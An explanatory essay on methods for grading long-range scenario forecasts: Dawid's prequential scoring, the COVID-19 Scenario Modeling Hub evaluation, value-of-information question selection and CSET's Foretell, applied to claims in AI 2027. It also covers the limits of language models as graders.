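The statistician Philip Dawid developed a method that suits stories, whose steps seem hard to score because they depend on each other. He called it the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). A forecaster gives a probability for the next event, sees what happens, and then gives a probability for the event after that. Once the sequence is over, a grader assesses all the forecasts together.

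*Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, a set of slides by Dawid, gives two rules that are useful for scenarios. Forecasters must commit to a forecast before they see the outcome, which Dawid calls "no peeping". Graders must use only the forecasts actually made for the events that occurred. An author therefore doesn't need a probability for every branch the future might take, provided they give the next forecast after each outcome.

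If the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, scoring them measures the group's current judgement. To score *AI 2027* itself, a grader would need conditional probabilities that its authors had written down in April 2025.

The probability of a whole sequence is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it (the chain rule). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a forecaster's total logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the sequence that occurred. The difference between two forecasters' totals is therefore the logarithm of their likelihood ratio.

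Suppose two authors forecast three steps, of which the first two happen and the third does not:

| Step | Author 1 | Author 2 | Outcome | Ratio for this step | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | Happened | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| B, given A | 0.70 | 0.60 | Happened | 1.17 | 1.87 |
| C, given A and B | 0.60 | 0.20 | Did not happen | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Author 1 leads after two steps but ends up slightly behind, despite being right about two of the three. The last ratio is 0.5 because Author 1 gave C a 40% chance of not happening and Author 2 gave it an 80% chance.

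Conditional probabilities also prevent double-counting when predictions overlap. Suppose an author gives a 50% chance each to a revenue target and a valuation target, while a rival gives 25% to each. If both targets are met and a grader treats them as independent, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 = 4 in the author's favor. But if the author gives the valuation target a 95% chance once the revenue target is met, and the rival gives it 90%, the correct ratio is 2 × 1.06, or about 2.1, because the second hit adds almost no evidence for the author over the rival.

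Dawid's approach is to judge forecasts by their performance and ignore the theory behind them. It uses past performance to assess future performance, so it works best when the coming events resemble the ones already scored.

### When a scenario's assumptions fail

Some forecasts apply only if an assumption holds. The AI Futures Project's recent dates, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Epidemic modellers had to score many such forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic.

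The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually formed by pairing a high or low assumption about one uncertainty, such as vaccine uptake, with a high or low assumption about another, such as how easily a new variant spread. Four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each scenario for the next 12 to 52 weeks.

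In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton and colleagues (2023) judged the assumptions separately from the projections. They had enough data to check 19 pairs of high and low assumptions, and the true value fell between the two in 14. But in half of the rounds, an unanticipated variant became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

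To judge the projections, they excluded the weeks after such a variant took over, then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of the original material. They scored the hub's combined projection, which pooled the teams' results, against two alternatives:

| Outcome | Error compared with assuming no change | Error compared with forecasts made four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
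| Cases | 46% lower | 48% higher |
| Hospital admissions | 39% lower | 41% higher |
| Deaths | 58% lower | 104% higher |

The hub's projections clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. They did worse than the four-week forecasts, but those forecasters had more recent data for most of the period. However, Howerton and colleagues acknowledged that choosing the most realistic scenarios afterwards may have favoured the hub, because ordinary forecasters don't make four different guesses.

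Realistic assumptions did not guarantee accurate projections. Before the Delta wave, the hub's assumptions covered the variant's true ability to spread, but its projections missed the wave's timing and size. In 43% of the comparisons, the most realistic scenarios and weeks did not produce the most accurate projections, which suggests that some of the others were right for the wrong reasons. Kokotajlo's 2021 prediction about AI assistants was also right for the wrong reasons, since they arrived when he predicted but came about in a different way.

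A grader of *AI 2027* could copy this separation. If companies paused development in 2027, the grader would stop scoring the technical forecasts and record separately that the assumption of continued development had failed. The authors would need to define a pause in advance. Otherwise they could blame any miss on a failed assumption, and a reader could use the same excuse to dismiss any hit.

### Choosing questions that would change someone's mind

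A grader can score every early claim correctly and still learn nothing about the later steps if the two are barely related. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had this problem. Morris explained in a post written with the institute that many of the short-run answers could not show who was right about 2100, because both camps had expected them.

The institute then looked for better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

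The researchers ranked the questions by their value of information, meaning how much uncertainty a person expects the answer to remove. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is highest for a probability of 50% and zero for a certainty:

H(p) = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The value of a question is the person's entropy now minus the entropy they expect to have after learning the answer. Dividing by the entropy now gives the share of uncertainty that the question should remove. The following examples are invented, for someone who gives extinction a 10% chance:

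| Early event | Chance of the event | Credence if it happens | Credence if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible warning sign | 50% | 15% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Near-proof of danger | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| Widely expected benchmark score | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

The near-proof would change the person's view a lot, but it is so unlikely that they can't expect to learn much by waiting for it. The benchmark score will probably arrive, but it will change their view little.

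Among the questions due to resolve in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and governments would respond ineffectively. The superforecasters expected the answer to remove 6.3% of their uncertainty, compared with 1.7% for a question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and less than 0.3% for the most informative of the popular questions.

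These percentages are low even for the best questions, which suggests that no single early step should settle anyone's view of the ending. The estimates are also rough, because they come from eight people who answered difficult questions quickly, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as much as they predicted. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions and estimate the chance of extinction given each possible answer.

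McCaslin and colleagues also defined a value of discrimination, which is how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. This measure is more useful for choosing between the takeoff view and its nearest rival, because an event can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer, for example if both would raise their estimates by the same factor.

### From clusters of questions to scenarios

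Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed attaching several early questions to each long-run outcome. Each question should be closely related to the outcome but not to the other questions, so that every answer adds something new. To compare questions, they ask a panel of forecasters how likely the outcome would be if an early event happened and if it didn't. Their evidence ratio is then:

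evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts ÷ typical disagreement within the panel

In one illustration, the early event is AI becoming strong at software engineering by 2030. The chance that world economic growth exceeds 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if this happens and 10% if it doesn't. If the typical disagreement (the standard deviation) is 10 percentage points, the ratio is 35 divided by 10, or 3.5. The comparison event is the Boston Red Sox winning baseball's World Series. The chance of rapid growth is 15% whether or not they win, so the ratio is zero.

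A high ratio shows that forecasters agree on what an event would mean, but they could all be mistaken. Karger and colleagues admitted that nobody knows how quickly the links between early events and later outcomes weaken, and that there is no objective way to check whether experts have picked good early signs.

CSET tried a simpler version with real forecasts in its project Foretell, which followed an idea that Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock had promoted in *Foreign Affairs*. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes the idea as combining scenario planning with clusters of questions that give early signs of which future is coming.

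*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025 that differ in how tense US-China relations are and how well the AI industry is doing. It breaks each scenario into trends and each trend into measurable quantities. Forecasters predicted these quantities, and the researchers compared the predictions with an extrapolation from past data.

Trade between the United States and China shows how the comparison works. Past data implied $635 billion for 2020, with a 95% confidence interval $151 billion wide. The forecasters expected $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. Dividing the gaps by the width of the interval puts different quantities on the same scale:

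forecast departure from trend = (510 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.8

actual departure from trend = (560 − 635) ÷ 151 = −0.5

The forecasters' error was therefore 0.3 and the trend's was 0.5. In March 2021 CSET reported results for the first 16 quantities. The forecasters' average error was 0.28, compared with 0.54 for the trend. They did better than the trend on nine quantities, worse on two and about the same on five. The sample was small, and some forecasters could have seen data from part of the period they were predicting.

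The results show that people can sometimes predict when a trend will break, but not that CSET chose the right trends for its scenarios. In the initial forecasts, rising tensions and growing military spending on AI research fit two of the three scenarios equally well. Page and colleagues had to look at commercial investment in AI research to tell those two apart.

### A procedure for AI scenarios

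These methods can be combined into a procedure that a scenario's authors and critics could agree on at publication:

1. List every claim to be graded, with a deadline, a source of data and any assumptions. Choose at least two graders who did not help to write the scenario.
2. Ask the authors for the probability of each claim, given the outcomes of the claims before it.
3. Ask people with rival views for their probabilities on the same claims, and record what a simple extension of past trends would predict.
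4. After each deadline, have the graders decide separately whether the claim came true, without telling them who predicted what.
5. Calculate each forecaster's scores, and publish the likelihood ratio for every claim as well as the total.
6. Report later steps separately, with everyone's current probabilities and no credit for the early ones.

The likelihood ratios automatically give more weight to claims on which the views differ. If the authors give a benchmark score an 85% chance and their rivals give it 80%, a hit multiplies the odds on the authors' view by only 1.06. Three such hits multiply the odds by 1.2, while a single hit on a claim to which the authors gave 30% and their rivals 10% multiplies them by 3. A grader who prefers a weighted hit count can base the weights on the gaps between forecasts, but has to set them before the outcomes are known.

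Blind grading will be hard for a scenario as famous as *AI 2027* because many graders would recognise its claims. It would help to mix those claims with ones from rival scenarios, and to ask graders a neutral question ("What was the leading company's annual revenue?") instead of whether a prediction came true.

### Three claims from AI 2027

The example below scores three of the scenario's claims for 2026, using probabilities invented for illustration. Because these probabilities were chosen after the events, they break the rule against peeping, and the results are not evidence for either view.

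| Claim for 2026 | Takeoff view | Fast progress without takeoff | Trend baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Happened |
| China pools its AI research around one company | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Has not happened |
| AI makes algorithmic progress at least 1.9 times as fast | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Probably happened |

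Each probability assumes the outcomes in the rows above it. If the speed-up is genuine, the likelihood ratio between the takeoff view and its nearest rival is:

(0.60 ÷ 0.55) × (0.60 ÷ 0.85) × (0.30 ÷ 0.10) = 1.09 × 0.71 × 3 = 2.3

The scenario was right about revenue, but this hardly changes the odds of the takeoff view. The failed claim about China lowers those odds by almost a third, and the speed-up more than offsets the drop.

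| Forecast | Brier score if the speed-up is real |
|---|---|
| Takeoff view | 0.27 |
| *AI 2027* read as certain | 0.33 |
| Fast progress without takeoff | 0.35 |
| Trend baseline | 0.39 |

But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for the speed-up. If AI did not speed up algorithmic progress that much, the last factor becomes 0.70 ÷ 0.90 and the total ratio falls to 0.6, which favours the rival. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 4 on the takeoff view against its rival would then give the takeoff view a 13% chance, compared with 37% if the speed-up was real. The graders should publish both numbers, because giving the claim half a point would hide how much the result depends on it.

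This calculation excludes the superhuman coder, the automated researcher and the takeover. The authors and their rivals would give new probabilities for each, and readers could see whether the early results had changed those estimates.

### Grading by language models

Grading hundreds of claims by hand takes a lot of time, so people have tried using language models. When the LessWrong grader tested o3-mini in February 2025, the model did poorly even at finding the predictions in Kokotajlo's story, before any scoring began. It listed 29, of which the grader accepted 23. The grader had found 33 by hand but had missed two that the model found.

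Some of o3-mini's mistakes would have distorted any score. It merged separate claims and gave a claim from the 2024 chapter a date of 2030. It also left out the claim that AIs would not cleverly deceive people in 2024, which is more relevant to a takeover than most of the other claims. It graded one prediction about 2030 as if that date had already passed.

Even with web access, which o3-mini lacked, a model can leave out claims that should be graded. When Claude graded *Situational Awareness* for Harris in 2026, a human reader had to point out that it had omitted the arms race with China. This is a good reason to have people agree on the list of claims before grading begins.

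Hindsight is also a problem when language models do the grading. A recent model's training data may include *AI 2027*, criticism of it and news about what happened, which will bias the model's estimate of how difficult a prediction was. An older model whose training data ended before the scenario came out could estimate how likely each claim looked at the time. A newer model with web access could then check the outcome.

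For now, models seem most useful for collecting evidence and flagging claims on which human graders disagree. Before relying on a model to grade claims, researchers should have two people grade a random sample and compare the model's grades with theirs. Without a second human grader, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between o3-mini and the LessWrong grader came from errors by the model.
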